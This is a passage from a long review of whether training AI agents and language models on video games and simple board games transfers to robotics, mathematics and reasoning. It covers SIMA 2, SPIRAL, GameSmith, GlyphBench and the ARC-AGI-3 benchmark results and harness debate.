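Bolton and colleagues say that SIMA 2 still struggles with long tasks that need many steps of reasoning, precise control and understanding complicated scenes. Its memory is short because it has to react quickly. Game training also reduced some of the abilities it inherited from the original Gemini model. Its score fell by 15.4% on a mathematics test and 19.5% on a science test, both in relative terms. Bolton and colleagues call these losses modest, but other researchers hope for the opposite effect when they use text games to improve a model's mathematics.

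### From game worlds to robots

Bolton and colleagues hope that skills learned in virtual worlds will eventually transfer to robots. Their evidence is SIMA 2's navigation in Genie 3's realistic scenes, which they call a proof of concept. Moving to a robot is a much larger step than moving to more realistic images, because a robot must deal with weight, friction and the consequences of dropping something. OpenAI did transfer skills from simulation to a physical robot hand, but its engineers had built the simulation around the same hand and task.

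DeepMind's robots have improved in the meantime. ETV Bharat's *Gemini Robotics 2* (2026) describes a model that lets a humanoid robot walk, crouch and tie knots, and reports Google's claim that it adapts to a new robot body within hours. The article does not link these skills to practice in games. To show such a link, researchers would have to train two robot models that differ only in whether they used game data, and compare them on the same physical tasks.

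*From Multimodal LLMs to Generalist Embodied Agents* (2024) describes a language model adapted to video games, simulated robots, navigation and computer interfaces. The model picked up objects successfully in 83% of tests in unfamiliar simulated rooms. But it had trained on robot tasks as well as games, so the result does not show whether training on games helped.

### Variety of tasks or knowledge from text

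Two explanations for better transfer recur across these projects. Training on many different tasks may force a network to learn skills that work across them. Alternatively, a network trained on a large part of the internet may already have learned what a campfire is for and how games usually work.

AdA provides the clearest evidence that variety in training tasks helps, because it had no language pretraining and so knowledge from text cannot explain its results. Bauer and colleagues trained networks of matching sizes on pools of 200 million and 25 billion tasks. The larger pool produced better scores on held-out tasks, and the difference was greater for the larger network. But the held-out tasks came from the same generator as the training tasks, and the result on Spacer Tool suggests that the benefit shrinks when a task needs something the generator rarely produces.

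Gemini's results without game training show that knowledge from text is not enough to play games well. Flash-Lite succeeded on 3.2% of tasks in SIMA 2's ten training environments, and the larger Gemini Pro on 7.0%, even after considerable work on the prompts. These models had presumably read a great deal about such games, but they usually could not turn that knowledge into the right key presses at the right moment.

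Language pretraining nevertheless gave SIMA 2 abilities that game practice alone could not have supplied. SIMA 2 follows instructions in French, German and Mandarin, although all its game training was in English. It correctly identified the red house when told to go to the one coloured like a ripe tomato. The first SIMA often failed to recognise campfires that looked different from those in its training games, but SIMA 2 found and correctly identified one in *ASKA*.

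The improvement from SIMA to SIMA 2 can't be credited to language alone, however, because the researchers also added a training game, new kinds of data and RL. The following table sorts the systems by the two explanations:

| | One game, or no game training | Many games or tasks |
|---|---|---|
| **No language pretraining** | DQN and other Atari agents | XLand agents, AdA, the first SIMA |
| **Language pretraining** | Gemini without game training | SIMA 2 |

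Every cell has an example, but the researchers did not test them all on the same held-out games. A decisive experiment would do that, with networks of equal size. If S is the success rate on those games, it could also measure whether the two ingredients strengthen each other:

interaction = [S(text, many games) − S(text, one game)] − [S(no text, many games) − S(no text, one game)]

If training on a variety of games raised success by 20 points in networks with language pretraining and by 5 points in networks without it, the interaction would be 15 points. Pretraining would then be making practice on many games more useful, as well as contributing its own knowledge. The closest experiment so far is Gato's comparison of four starting points. Its results were different for almost every task, which is a reason not to expect one explanation to cover all games.

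In October 2026, Google researchers reported that four agents running on Gemini 4 Argon, a general-purpose language model, had defeated the final enemy in *Minecraft* without human help. Instead of using key presses, the agents wrote programs that controlled their characters through Mineflayer, a software library that is not specific to this challenge. According to Engadget's *Google Gemini 4 agents just beat Minecraft with no human intervention*, they wrote and ran 2,783 programs and died 605 times in just over 27 hours.

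CDN's *Cuatro agentes de IA Gemini se pasan Minecraft sin ayuda humana* points out that Mineflayer gave the agents structured information that a human player doesn't get, that the game was set to easy, and that the researchers documented only one run. Even so, the agents followed a plan for far longer than SIMA 2 could. Their success probably comes more from programming and from what people have written about *Minecraft* than from practice on a variety of games.

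*Minecraft* is a poor test of how a language model handles an unfamiliar game, because nearly everything in it is explained online. Bolton and colleagues chose *ASKA* partly because it was recent, but players had been discussing it since its early release in June 2024, and it resembles older survival games. A model can recall much less about a game that researchers design for the test and keep private, as in parts of ARC-AGI-3.

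## Language models trained by playing games and tested on mathematics and reasoning

After its training in video games, SIMA 2 scored lower on tests of mathematics and science than the Gemini model it was built from. Several research teams have reported the opposite effect with much simpler games. They further train a pretrained language model by RL on games such as tic-tac-toe or Snake, then test it on mathematics or science questions, which the game training does not include.

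A language model trained by playing games can be reused on tasks that are not games, because it receives both board positions and algebra problems as text.

The models in these experiments are far from superhuman. Most adults can play tic-tac-toe perfectly, and a game between two perfect players always ends in a draw. One of the trained models discussed below won only 54% of its tic-tac-toe games against Gemini 2.0 Flash, a general-purpose language model. The experiments can therefore show whether RL on a closed game changes a network in ways that are useful elsewhere, but not whether skill at AlphaZero's level would help with anything else. The models were also pretrained on an enormous amount of human writing, including mathematics, so a good result reflects the pretraining as well as the games.

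### Self-play with a language model

In *SPIRAL*, Liu, Yu and colleagues (2025) trained language models on tic-tac-toe, Kuhn poker and Simple Negotiation, all two-player games. Kuhn poker uses only a jack, a queen and a king. Each player stakes one chip, receives one card, and can then check, bet, call or fold. In Simple Negotiation, the players trade goods such as wheat and wood that are worth different amounts to each of them.

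On each turn, the model reads a description of the game so far, writes out its reasoning, and ends with a move. It learns by self-play and receives a reward only at the end of the game, with no separate score for its reasoning. Training makes everything the winner wrote, including the reasoning, more likely and everything the loser wrote less likely.

Moving first is an advantage in tic-tac-toe, so some wins say more about the seat than about the play. Liu and colleagues corrected for this by keeping a running average b of the results for each seat in each game:

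advantage = R − b

new b = 0.95 × old b + 0.05 × R

where R is the result of the game just played (+1, 0 or −1). If the first player's average is 0.3, a win from that seat has an advantage of 0.7 and a loss has −1.3. The second player's average is then −0.3, so a win from the worse seat has an advantage of 1.3 and changes the network more.

Without this correction, the model gradually stopped writing out any reasoning before its moves. Its average score on mathematics tests fell from 35% to 12% at about the same time. Any benefit the games have for mathematics therefore seems to depend on the model writing out its reasoning.

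### Results on different models

Liu and colleagues tested the models on eight benchmarks. Six contain mathematics problems, many from competitions. The others are GPQA-Diamond, a set of graduate-level science questions, and MMLU-Pro, which covers many academic subjects. For comparison, they trained copies of each model to imitate 25,000 games that a larger model, Qwen3-32B, had won. The table gives average scores in percent.

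| Model | Before game training | After imitating the larger model | After self-play |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B-Base | 34.0 | 39.7 | 44.5 |
| Qwen3-8B-Base | 39.5 | 46.1 | 49.6 |
| Octothinker-8B-Base | 25.8 | 27.0 | 33.8 |
| Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct | 23.9 | 25.0 | 25.9 |
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B | 60.4 | 58.3 | 61.8 |

The three base models, which had not yet been trained to follow instructions or hold a conversation, gained between 8 and 10.5 percentage points from self-play. Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, which already followed instructions, gained 2.0 points, and the DeepSeek model, which had already been trained to reason, gained 1.4. Three training runs of Qwen3-4B-Base with different random seeds averaged 44.5 with a spread of about half a point, so chance variation between training runs does not explain its gain.

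Training on Kuhn poker alone raised Qwen3-4B-Base's score by 9.4 points to 43.4, which accounts for most of the 10.5-point gain. It is surprising that a three-card game helps so much with competition mathematics, and much of the later research has tried to explain why.

The trained model also did better than the untrained model on harder versions of its games. Its win rate against Gemini 2.0 Flash fell from 54% to 27% when the tic-tac-toe board grew from 3 by 3 to 5 by 5, but only from 54% to 50% when the poker deck grew from three cards to five. The untrained model won 5.5% of its games on the larger board and 21.9% with the larger deck.

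In *STRATAGEM*, Feng, Yin and colleagues (2026) partly reproduced the result when they ran SPIRAL's published code on Qwen3-4B-Base as a comparison for their own method. Their SPIRAL-trained model scored 42.3% on Minerva Math, close to the original 42.6%, but about 71% on MATH500, compared with 78.2% in the original. On AMC-23, a set of competition problems, it scored 45%, below the 50% they measured for the untrained model. Liu and colleagues had reported that training raised the AMC-23 score from 42.4% to 61.6%.

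The drop on AMC-23 is weaker evidence than it looks. The test has 40 problems, so 5 points equal two problems, and Liu and colleagues averaged their scores over 32 attempts at each one. The shortfall on MATH500 is harder to dismiss because that test has 500 problems. The gain from self-play is probably real for this model, but its size may depend on details of the training and testing.

### Case analysis in poker and in algebra

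Liu and colleagues think that the games teach habits of reasoning that also work in mathematics. Their main example is splitting a problem into cases. Suppose the model holds the jack, the lowest card, and its opponent bets. The model considers both options and folds, because folding loses only the chip it has already staked, while calling would lose a second chip as well, since the jack cannot win.

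The model can make the same comparison with any card. If p is its chance of holding the higher card, then

value of calling = 2 × p − 2 × (1 − p) = 4p − 2

Folding is worth −1, so calling is better whenever p is above 1/4. With the jack, p is 0. With the queen, p depends on how often the opponent bluffs with the jack.

The algebra problem asks for whole numbers m and n that satisfy

m² + 2 × 3^n = m × (2^(n+1) − 1)

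The trained model tried one value of n at a time:

- For n = 0, 1 and 2, the equation has no real solutions. With n = 2, for example, it becomes m² + 18 = 7m.
- For n = 3, it becomes m² + 54 = 15m, which gives m = 6 or m = 9.
- For n = 4, it becomes m² + 162 = 31m, which has no whole-number solutions.
- For n = 5, it becomes m² + 486 = 63m, which gives m = 9 or m = 54.

In both problems the model lists the possibilities and works out each one. The poker player has only two options, so the list for that problem is complete. But in the algebra problem n can be any size, and a full solution would have to prove that no value above 5 works. The solution Liu and colleagues print stops at n = 5. A test that checks only the final answer would not penalise this omission.

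To measure how common such habits were, Liu and colleagues had another language model, GPT-4.1, classify 290 poker games and 46,792 mathematics solutions. By the end of training, case analysis appeared in 72% of the poker reasoning and 71% of the mathematics. Expected-value calculations like the one above appeared in 78% of the poker reasoning but only 28% of the mathematics, plausibly because few mathematics problems involve choosing under uncertainty.

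These figures, which Liu and colleagues describe as rates of transfer, don't show that the habits came from poker. Mathematicians often split problems into cases, and the model's pretraining data included their work. A useful comparison would be a model that improved by the same amount through another kind of training. If that model used case analysis just as often, poker would not be the reason for the habit.

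How often a type of reasoning appears is also a poor guide to its quality. In one of the printed examples of expected-value reasoning, the model has to find the average of A + BC + DEF over all orderings of six numbers. It multiplies the average of B by the average of C to get the average of BC. That is correct for independent quantities, but B and C are not independent, because they are always two different members of the same six numbers. The step is valid only if all six numbers are equal.

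Feng and colleagues tried to reward transferable reasoning directly. They pointed out that a model can win at poker with rules such as "king beats queen", which are no help in mathematics. In their method, GPT-4 grades the reasoning in each game on two scales, and the grades change the advantage used in training:

adjusted advantage = advantage × φ + 0.2 × ψ

Here φ runs from 0 to 1 and measures how abstract the reasoning is. The other grade, ψ, runs from −1 to 1 and measures whether the reasoning deepens and builds on itself from turn to turn. A win with an advantage of 0.7, a φ of 0.5 and a ψ of 1 is worth 0.35 + 0.2 = 0.55.

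With this method, Qwen3-4B-Base went from 10% to 20% on the 2024 AIME, an American mathematics contest (from three to six of 30 problems), and gained 10 points on a programming test. However, the reward is no longer fully verifiable, which was part of what made games attractive for training. GPT-4 gives high grades for listing cases and computing expected values, which are useful in mathematics, so some of the improvement may come from GPT-4's grading rather than from the games.

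### How much of the gain comes from the games

Training only on games can't show whether other material would have worked as well. *GAMESMITH* (Li, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) compared several kinds of training material. The researchers had a language model write new two-player games inside fixed templates that control the reward and any hidden information. A second language model then wrote its own version of each game from the same description, and the researchers rejected any game whose two versions ever gave different outcomes. They added the resulting 26 games to SPIRAL's three.

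Qwen3-32B first played the games against itself, and a smaller model learned to reproduce its reasoning and moves. The smaller model then trained further through self-play RL. The table shows the results for Qwen3-4B-Base. Its starting score is higher than in SPIRAL because Li and colleagues averaged over a different set of 13 benchmarks, including tests of logic and object tracking.

| Training of Qwen3-4B-Base | Average score | Change |
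|---|---|---|
| None | 45.5 | |
| Imitating moves in GameSmith's games, with the reasoning removed | 28.8 | −16.7 |
| Imitating reasoning on problems that are not games | 60.8 | +15.3 |
| Imitating reasoning in SPIRAL's three games | 60.6 | +15.1 |
| Imitating reasoning in GameSmith's games | 62.5 | +17.0 |
| The same, followed by self-play | 64.9 | +19.4 |

Imitating the larger model produced 17.0 of the 19.4 points gained, and self-play produced the other 2.4. Most of the 17.0 did not depend on games, since imitating the same model's reasoning on ordinary problems produced a gain of 15.3. By this accounting, games were responsible for about 4 points, made up of the 2.4 from self-play and the 1.7 that imitation gained from using games instead of ordinary problems.

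The order of training affects these shares. Self-play came second in GameSmith, after the easiest improvements had been made. SPIRAL started self-play directly from the base model and gained 10.5 points on its own benchmarks, so self-play might have had a larger share in GameSmith if it had come first.

The model in the second row of the table, which learned only the moves, did much worse on the benchmarks than one with no extra training, because it had learned to answer without thinking first. Like the collapse in SPIRAL, this suggests that the written reasoning is what matters for the benchmarks.

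The mathematics scores are the best evidence for training on games. The model trained to imitate reasoning in GameSmith's games averaged 45.7% on mathematics, compared with 40.6% for the one trained on ordinary problems, even though 43% of the ordinary problems were competition mathematics. Li and colleagues attribute the advantage of GameSmith's games over SPIRAL's to the arithmetic in GameSmith's scoring rules, such as adding up hands of cards or reaching a target sum. The model trained on ordinary problems did slightly better on logic and spatial problems.

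Adding more kinds of games helped more than adding more recorded games. With the number of recorded games held constant, the average score rose from 59.1 with 4 families of games to 63.5 with 23. With all 29 families, about 1,000 recorded games were enough for a score of 62.3, and adding more made almost no difference. AdA also benefited from a wide range of training tasks, though it needed billions of them.

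Two other models showed the same pattern, but Mistral-Nemo-Instruct-2407 did not. It scored 43.1 before training, 53.7 after imitating reasoning on ordinary problems, 47.9 after training on GameSmith's games and 42.7 after training on SPIRAL's. Ordinary problems were therefore the best training material for this model, and results from the Qwen models may not apply to others.

Self-play added 2.4 points for Qwen3-4B-Base, 2.8 for the larger Qwen3-8B-Base, 0.9 for Mistral-Nemo and 0.3 for GLM-4-9B. Even these gains depended on a new way of correcting for luck and seat. GameSmith has hundreds of versions of its games, and a training run plays each one only a few times, so a running average for each version is unreliable. Li and colleagues combined two estimates of the expected result:

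baseline = (K × average of the other plays + κ × prediction) ÷ (K + κ)

The prediction is based on the game's rules and size and on results in similar games. Each version is played five times in a row, so K, the number of other plays, is 4, and the researchers set κ to 4. If the other four plays average 0.5 and the prediction is 0.1, the baseline is 0.3, and a win counts for 0.7 before a further adjustment for the position on the board. When SPIRAL's correction was used instead, self-play on the same games changed the four models' scores by only 0.2, 1.7, −0.6 and −0.2 points.

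### Games compared with mathematics and code

For comparison, Liu and colleagues also trained Qwen3-4B-Base by RL on mathematics. Its average on their eight benchmarks rose to 46.0, slightly above the 44.5 it reached through games. Mathematics training has an obvious advantage on the six benchmarks that test mathematics, but it also raised the model's score on the science questions of GPQA-Diamond from 30.6% to 43.7%, compared with 40.1% after game training. On MMLU-Pro, game training gave a slightly higher score, 58.5% against 56.8%.

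Practice at mathematics therefore carried over to other subjects about as well as practice at games did. Models trained on both scored higher, at 47.9 when mathematics came first and 46.5 when games came first. But these models had more training in total, so the figures don't show that the extra time was better spent on games than on more mathematics.

Models that read images show a similar pattern. In *Play to Generalize*, Xie, Ma and colleagues (2025) trained Qwen2.5-VL-7B by RL on Snake and on a puzzle called Rotation, in which the model decides whether a 3D object has turned by 90 or 180 degrees. The model's average score on three tests of mathematics with pictures rose from 47.7% to 50.6%. Its average on CLEVR+, a pair of tests that ask arithmetic questions about pictures of simple objects, rose from 54.9% to 81.7%.

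Training on mathematics also produced a large gain on CLEVR+. MM-Eureka, a version of the same model that other researchers had trained by RL on mathematics, scored 79.3% on CLEVR+ and 50.1% on the three mathematics tests. Xie and colleagues also report that their game-trained model beat MM-Eureka by 28.7 points on geometry, but that gap comes mostly from one of the two geometry tests, where MM-Eureka scored 3.8% and the original model had scored 45.6%. MM-Eureka may have scored so low because the marking software could not read its answers. On the other geometry test it scored 53.1%, close to the game-trained model's score.

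The small gain in mathematics also depended on the instructions that came with the games. The Snake instructions told the model to reason mathematically, for example by calculating distances to the nearest apple. Training on Snake with these instructions raised the mathematics average from 47.7% to 49.4%. Training without them raised it only to 48.0%, although CLEVR+ still rose to 80.4%.

Creus Castanyer, Côté and colleagues (2026), in *GLYPHBENCH*, compared games, mathematics and code more directly. The games include mazes, dungeons and simplified arcade games, all drawn as grids of text symbols. They trained Qwen3.5-4B by RL on 100 of these games, and separate copies on 100 mathematics problems and 100 programming problems. They then tested all the models on Reasoning Gym, a collection of problems that a program generates and checks.

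| Training of Qwen3.5-4B | Accuracy on Reasoning Gym | Gain in points |
|---|---|---|
| None | 56.04% | |
| 100 programming problems | 58.98% | 2.94 |
| 100 mathematics problems | 62.29% | 6.25 |
| 100 games | 63.48% | 7.44 |

The model trained on games scored 1.19 points higher than the one trained on mathematics, with a 95% interval from 0.38 to 2.02. This interval accounts for chance variation in the test but not in training, and the researchers trained each model only once. The table shows results with a limit of about 32,000 tokens per answer. With limits of about 2,000 and 8,000 tokens, the model trained on mathematics did best.

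Another disadvantage for mathematics in this comparison is that the mathematics model was trained on the same 100 problems throughout, while each game can produce new starting situations indefinitely. The mathematics model's training reward soon stopped rising. The result shows that training on 100 games can be at least as useful as training on 100 fixed problems, but it doesn't show how games compare with a large collection of problems such as the one Liu and colleagues used.

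Of the 31 kinds of task in the Reasoning Gym test, 8 are games and puzzles, where training on games could be expected to help. The model trained on games also improved on the other 23, from 48.5% to 58.1% with the 8,000-token limit. At that limit it gained 12.3 points in algebra and 8.2 in games, so resemblance to the training games can't fully explain the improvement.

The gains did not extend to more familiar tests. On MathArena, a collection of recent mathematics competitions, Qwen3.5-4B scored 78.6% before the game training and 78.4% after it. Its score fell from 9.6% to 7.2% on SWE-bench Verified, which tests whether a model can repair real software, and rose from 8.0% to 8.9% on a harder version. All three changes are small enough to be due to chance. Unlike the base models in SPIRAL, Qwen3.5-4B was already strong at competition mathematics before it was trained on games.

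### Why RL and imitation carry over differently

When Xie and colleagues trained their model to imitate correct answers in Snake instead of using RL, its mathematics average fell from 47.7% to 38.0% and its geometry average from 44.8% to 32.1%. RL on the same data improved both. In Liu and colleagues' experiments, the DeepSeek model similarly lost 2.1 points from imitating Qwen3-32B's games but gained 1.4 from self-play. In GameSmith, however, imitation produced most of the improvement.

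The difference probably lies in the text the model learns from. In RL, the model writes its own reasoning, and training only makes some of what it already writes more or less likely, so it should do little to change how the model handles unrelated questions. In imitation, training pushes the model towards text from another source, which can improve its reasoning or damage it.

Copying a larger model's reasoning helps a base model that has never been taught to reason step by step, because the larger model's reasoning is usually better than its own. A model that already reasons well has less to gain from copying and can lose good habits. If the training text contains moves without reasoning, the model learns to skip the reasoning, as in the second row of the GameSmith table. Xie and colleagues also suggest that imitation encourages memorising the training data. None of these experiments measured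 the causes separately.

### Whether the training adds ability or brings it out

A sceptic can accept all these gains but deny that the games taught the models anything about mathematics. On this view, the pretrained models already had the ability to solve many of the problems but often failed to use it, and almost any further training would have helped.

Research on mathematics training gave this view some support. In *Spurious Rewards* (2025), Rulin Shao and colleagues found that a language model's mathematics scores can rise even when its rewards are random. Random rewards contain no information about which answers are right, so any improvement they cause must come from strengthening something the model could already do. Rewarding a model for winning at poker might work in the same way.

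Liu and colleagues replied with an experiment in which the model played an opponent that moved at random. Luck decided more of these games, but the model's reasoning did not improve, and its training collapsed. This counts against the idea that any reward improves reasoning. It does not fully test that idea, though, because the rewards were not random. Good play still wins more often than bad play against a random opponent. A more direct test would keep the self-play games and decide the winner by tossing a coin.

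Xie and colleagues trained a copy of their model on Snake with randomly chosen moves marked as correct. It scored 55.4% on CLEVR+, about the same as the 54.9% before training, while the copy trained on the true answers scored 82.6%. The information in the reward clearly mattered for this model.

That result rules out the simplest version of the sceptic's explanation. The more general version, in which an accurate reward works mainly by selecting good habits the model already had, is still possible, and several findings fit it.

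In Pig Dice, players keep rolling a die to collect points and lose the turn's points if they roll a 1. Qwen3-4B-Base won 0.2% of its games against Gemini 2.0 Flash. After SPIRAL training on only tic-tac-toe, which has no dice, it won 97.6%. An instruction-trained model that had not been through SPIRAL also won 97.6%. Tic-tac-toe is unlikely to have taught the base model when to stop rolling, so it probably lost at first because it failed to give usable moves. Before training, its games of tic-tac-toe, poker and negotiation lasted an average of only 1.7 moves, which suggests that many ended because of an unusable move.

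The sizes of the gains suggest the same thing. Base models gained a lot, while models already trained to reason or follow instructions gained little. In GameSmith, almost all of the benefit came within about 1,000 recorded games, which is very little material for learning new mathematics but may be enough for learning to work through a problem step by step.

Part of the improvement in GlyphBench may come from the model finishing more of its answers within the 32,000-token limit. On Reasoning Gym, 22.6% of answers hit the limit before the game training and 6.5% did afterwards. That 16-point fall is more than twice the gain in accuracy. The average answer also became about a third shorter. Creus Castanyer and colleagues note that training on mathematics and code shortened answers too, so shorter answers can't explain why training on games worked better.

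Giving the models many attempts at each problem would separate the two explanations better. If a model solves a problem with probability p on each attempt, the probability that at least one of k attempts succeeds is

1 − (1 − p)^k

Suppose training raises a model's chance of solving a problem in one attempt from 20% to 50%. Given 20 attempts, the untrained model has about a 99% chance of solving it at least once, so the trained model's advantage almost disappears. If the untrained model's chance were zero, more attempts would not help it. An advantage that remains after many attempts would therefore be evidence of new ability.

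Creus Castanyer and colleagues allowed three attempts at each problem. The model trained on mathematics solved 74.7% of the problems and the model trained on games solved 74.2%, a difference that chance could explain. Three attempts are too few to tell whether either model had learned to solve anything new.

Whether game training teaches a language model new abilities or brings out ones it already has matters little to someone who only wants a better model, because bringing out a seldom-used ability is also useful. It matters a great deal for what the experiments imply about systems such as AlphaZero, which start from random weights and so have no knowledge of mathematics for games to bring out.

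### Playing strength and reasoning

SPIRAL's experiments with fixed opponents suggest that the models that become strongest at a game don't necessarily improve the most on other problems. A model that practised against Gemini 2.0 Flash-Lite went from winning none of its games to winning 62.5%. Yet when Liu and colleagues trained Qwen3-4B-Base at poker against the same opponent, its average on the eight benchmarks fell slightly, from 34.0 to 33.4. Training against a Mistral model lowered it to 29.6.

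Liu and colleagues think that a model facing a fixed opponent learns to exploit that opponent's habits, much as the attacker trained against KataGo did. In self-play, the opponent changes whenever the model does, so a strategy that exploits it soon stops working. The self-play model's win rate against Gemini 2.0 Flash rose from 12.5% to 67.4% while its benchmark scores improved.

A model's win rate can therefore rise while its reasoning improves greatly or not at all, depending on how the model learned to win. None of these experiments took a model anywhere near superhuman strength. At that level, the gains might continue, level off or reverse as the model specialised in its game.

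## General-purpose models on games they have not seen

The experiments with tic-tac-toe and Snake tested whether learning to play games affects reasoning. Researchers can also test whether models with broad abilities can play unfamiliar games. If skill at games and broad competence go together, a language model that writes software and solves competition mathematics should cope with a game it has never seen. Chess and *Minecraft* are equally poor tests of this because a model may recall good advice about them. ARC-AGI-3 is the most prominent attempt at a better test.

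### Games without instructions

The ARC Prize Foundation, a non-profit that Chollet co-founded, built 135 games for the benchmark and describes them in *ARC-AGI-3* (2026). Each game appears as a 64 by 64 grid of coloured cells. Depending on the game, the player can press up to five keys, undo a move or click on a cell, and the game waits until the player acts. The player gets no instructions and has to work out the rules and the goal by trying things. Each game has at least six levels, which increasingly combine what the player learned in earlier ones. The designers avoided letters, numbers, familiar pictures and conventions such as green for "go", so a player needs little more than basic ideas about objects, geometry, physics and purposeful behaviour.

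These are still closed games, since fixed rules determine every result. The difference from chess is that the player has to discover the rules.

Anyone can play 25 of the games online. The foundation keeps the other 110 private, using 55 to test companies' models and 55 for a competition. The private games are harder than the public ones and mostly work in different ways, which limits how much a developer can gain by training on the public set.

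### How people did and how the score works

The foundation tested 414 candidate games on 486 members of the public in San Francisco. About ten people attempted each game, once and without instructions, and the foundation kept a game only if at least two of them finished every level. It therefore says that people can solve 100% of the games, although a typical person does not solve them all. In the results for the public games that accompany ARC Prize's *Measuring Human Performance on ARC-AGI-3*, players solved the whole game in 145 of 342 attempts, or 42%. All ten people who tried one of the games finished it, but only 2 of 14 finished another.

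The score rewards a model for completing levels in few actions. For each level, the human baseline is the number of actions taken by the median player among those who completed it. Then

level score = (human baseline ÷ model's actions)²

with a maximum of 1.15. Suppose the baseline is 10 actions. In the examples in ARC Prize's *ARC-AGI-3 Scoring Methodology*, a model that also takes 10 scores 100%, one that takes 20 scores 25%, and one that takes 100 scores 1%. Later levels count for more. In a game with five levels the weights are 1, 2, 3, 4 and 5, so a model that completes only the first four can score at most 10 ÷ 15 = 66.7%. If it also took twice the baseline number of actions on each of those four, its score for the game would be 0.25 × 10 ÷ 15 = 16.7%.

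Only actions in the game count. A model may think for as long as it likes between them.

momom2, in *momom2's shortform*, a forum post, objects that the foundation chose its metrics to guarantee high human scores. The complaint has some force, because the baseline leaves out everyone who failed the level. OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) estimates from the published game logs that the average tester scored 48% on the public games. A model with a score of 100% therefore plays much better than the average person who walked into the testing centre. The objection matters less for the first results, which were far below any reasonable human standard.

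### The scores since March 2026

When the foundation released the benchmark in March 2026, Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 had the best score, 0.50%. This figure uses the scoring adopted in April, when the foundation changed its baseline from the second-best player to the median player. In a game with six levels, the first level carries 1/21 of the weight. A model would average about 0.5% over 55 games if it completed only this introductory level, at human speed, in six of them and nothing in the other 49. The model had failed to work out nearly all of the games, since slow play can't explain a score that low.

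Six months later, OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra scored 62.7% or 99.9%, depending on the harness. A harness is the software that presents the game to the model, stores its memory and passes on its moves.

| Model and date of the result | Harness | Games | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6, March 2026 | Standard | Held back | 0.50% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol, July 2026 | Standard | Held back | 7.8% |
| Claude Opus 5, July 2026 | Standard | Held back | 30.16% |
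| GPT-6 Astra, September 2026 | Standard | Held back | 62.7% |
| GPT-6 Astra, September 2026 | Provider Adapter | Held back | 99.9% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol, July 2026 | Standard | Public | 13.3% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol, July 2026 | OpenAI's own | Public | 38.3% |

OpenAI investigated the low scores of GPT-5.6 Sol, Astra's predecessor, and found that the official harness deleted the model's private reasoning after every action, leaving only a record of the moves and some brief notes. Once the record exceeded 175,000 characters, the harness also deleted the oldest part. The model had to work out the game again at each move, with less and less evidence of what it had already tried. When OpenAI kept the reasoning and summarised older material instead of deleting it, a technique called compaction, Sol's score on the public games almost tripled, and the model wrote about a sixth as much text.

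*OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3*, from ARC Prize, describes the two setups the foundation now uses to test models. The Standard harness is the same for every company's model and carries forward only the notes the model writes. The Provider Adapter keeps the model's hidden reasoning from one move to the next and uses the provider's own tools to compact long conversations. Across its reasoning settings, Astra scored between 96.7% and 99.9% with the adapter and between 17.5% and 62.7% with the Standard harness.

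Early reports, including The Next Web's launch coverage, compared Astra's 99.9% with Sol's 7.8%. The outlet's later article, *OpenAI’s AGI number came from a harness, not the model*, points out that the two figures come from different harnesses. It also reports that Astra scored 34 percentage points higher with the adapter and no reasoning than with the Standard harness and maximum reasoning.

### How much of the work a harness does

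Harnesses differ in what they contribute. As an extreme example, the foundation released a program that scores 100% on the public games by replaying moves that people made. Another of its demonstrations, with as much human knowledge as possible built in, scored 95.3% on the public games, according to ARC Prize's *ARC-AGI Community Leaderboard*. Both scores provide little evidence of what the model inside the harness can do.

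A harness from Duke University, developed on three of the public games, lets a model search its own history by running code. With it, Claude Opus 4.6 went from 0% to 97.1% on a variant of one game but stayed at 0% on another. *ARC-AGI-3* treats this as evidence that a harness built around known games does not carry over to new ones. The 97.1% score also shows that the model could read the grid and carry out a plan with suitable help.

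The Provider Adapter contains no strategy for these games. It only lets the model see its own earlier thoughts, and every human player had access to theirs. On that argument, 99.9% is the fairer score to compare with people's, and the Standard harness partly measures how well a model writes notes to itself. ARC Prize replies that a truly general system should manage with the minimal setup, and that only a shared harness allows a fair comparison between companies. Judging which company's model is ahead requires the Standard score, but the Provider Adapter score deserves more weight on the question of whether any machine can learn these games as people do.

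The choice of harness does not account for most of the progress since March. On the Standard harness, the best score rose by 62 points. Sol scored 38.3% on the easier public games with its reasoning kept and its history compacted, while Astra scored 99.9% on the harder ones under similar conditions. Better memory helps a great deal, but only if the model has worked out something useful to remember.

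The effect may not be limited to OpenAI's models. After Astra's release, Strands Agents' *Our production SDK hit 99.95% on ARC-AGI-3* claimed that Claude Opus 5 had completed every level using the software vendor's harness. The model's official score is 30.16%. The vendor's score is self-reported and probably not comparable with the official one, because an outside company would normally have access only to the public games.

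### How Astra plays

With the Provider Adapter, Astra used fewer actions than the human baseline on 96% of levels, and about half as many on average. Models tended either to misunderstand a game or to play it about as efficiently as a person, whereas ARC Prize had expected them to need far more exploration than people even when they succeeded.

Astra's notes suggest how it does this. It made up a shorthand for each game and used it to write down the objects, their coordinates and the rules it had inferred, and then to list its next moves. In a separate test, the foundation let it run code. For a maze game with guards, it wrote one program to find routes, added others for combat and for predicting the guards' patrols, and checked the predictions against what happened on the screen.

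MuZero also planned with a learned model of each game, but it learned that model through very long practice and stored it in its network's weights. Astra builds its model during a single attempt at a game, without changing its weights, and writes it in a form people can read.

Scoring Astra by its number of actions understates its cost. Its best run cost $18,817 for 55 games, about $340 each, while the foundation paid people about $13 per attempt plus $5 for each success. The score also leaves out everything the model learned before the test, which would count against it under Chollet's definition of intelligence. Astra's result is strong evidence that it can learn such games from little play, but not that it learns as efficiently as a person by that definition.

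### The same game in three formats

The way a game reaches the model can matter as much as its memory. Creus Castanyer and colleagues, whose text games improved a small model's reasoning, also tested larger models on Craftax, a survival game in which the player explores, gathers resources and fights through nine floors. They showed GPT-5.6 Sol the same game in three formats and averaged its results over five attempts in each:

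- As a grid of symbols with a legend, it earned 11.4% of the maximum reward.
- As pixels, it earned 3.7%.
- As the game's original text description, it earned 0.3%.

Sol scored 38 times as high in Craftax with the best input format as with the worst, although the weights, rules and harness were the same. The grid shows directly which objects are next to each other, and the legend names them. With the original text, the model has to rebuild the map from descriptions of positions, and with pixels it has to recognise the objects first. A result of 0.3% would therefore have been a poor guide to how well Sol can plan in the game.

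The low scores still reflect a real limitation, though. The comparison shows that Sol's difficulty lay largely in reading the game, but reading a game is part of playing it. A player that fails when the same situation appears in another form is limited, as some of the Atari agents were when objects changed colour.

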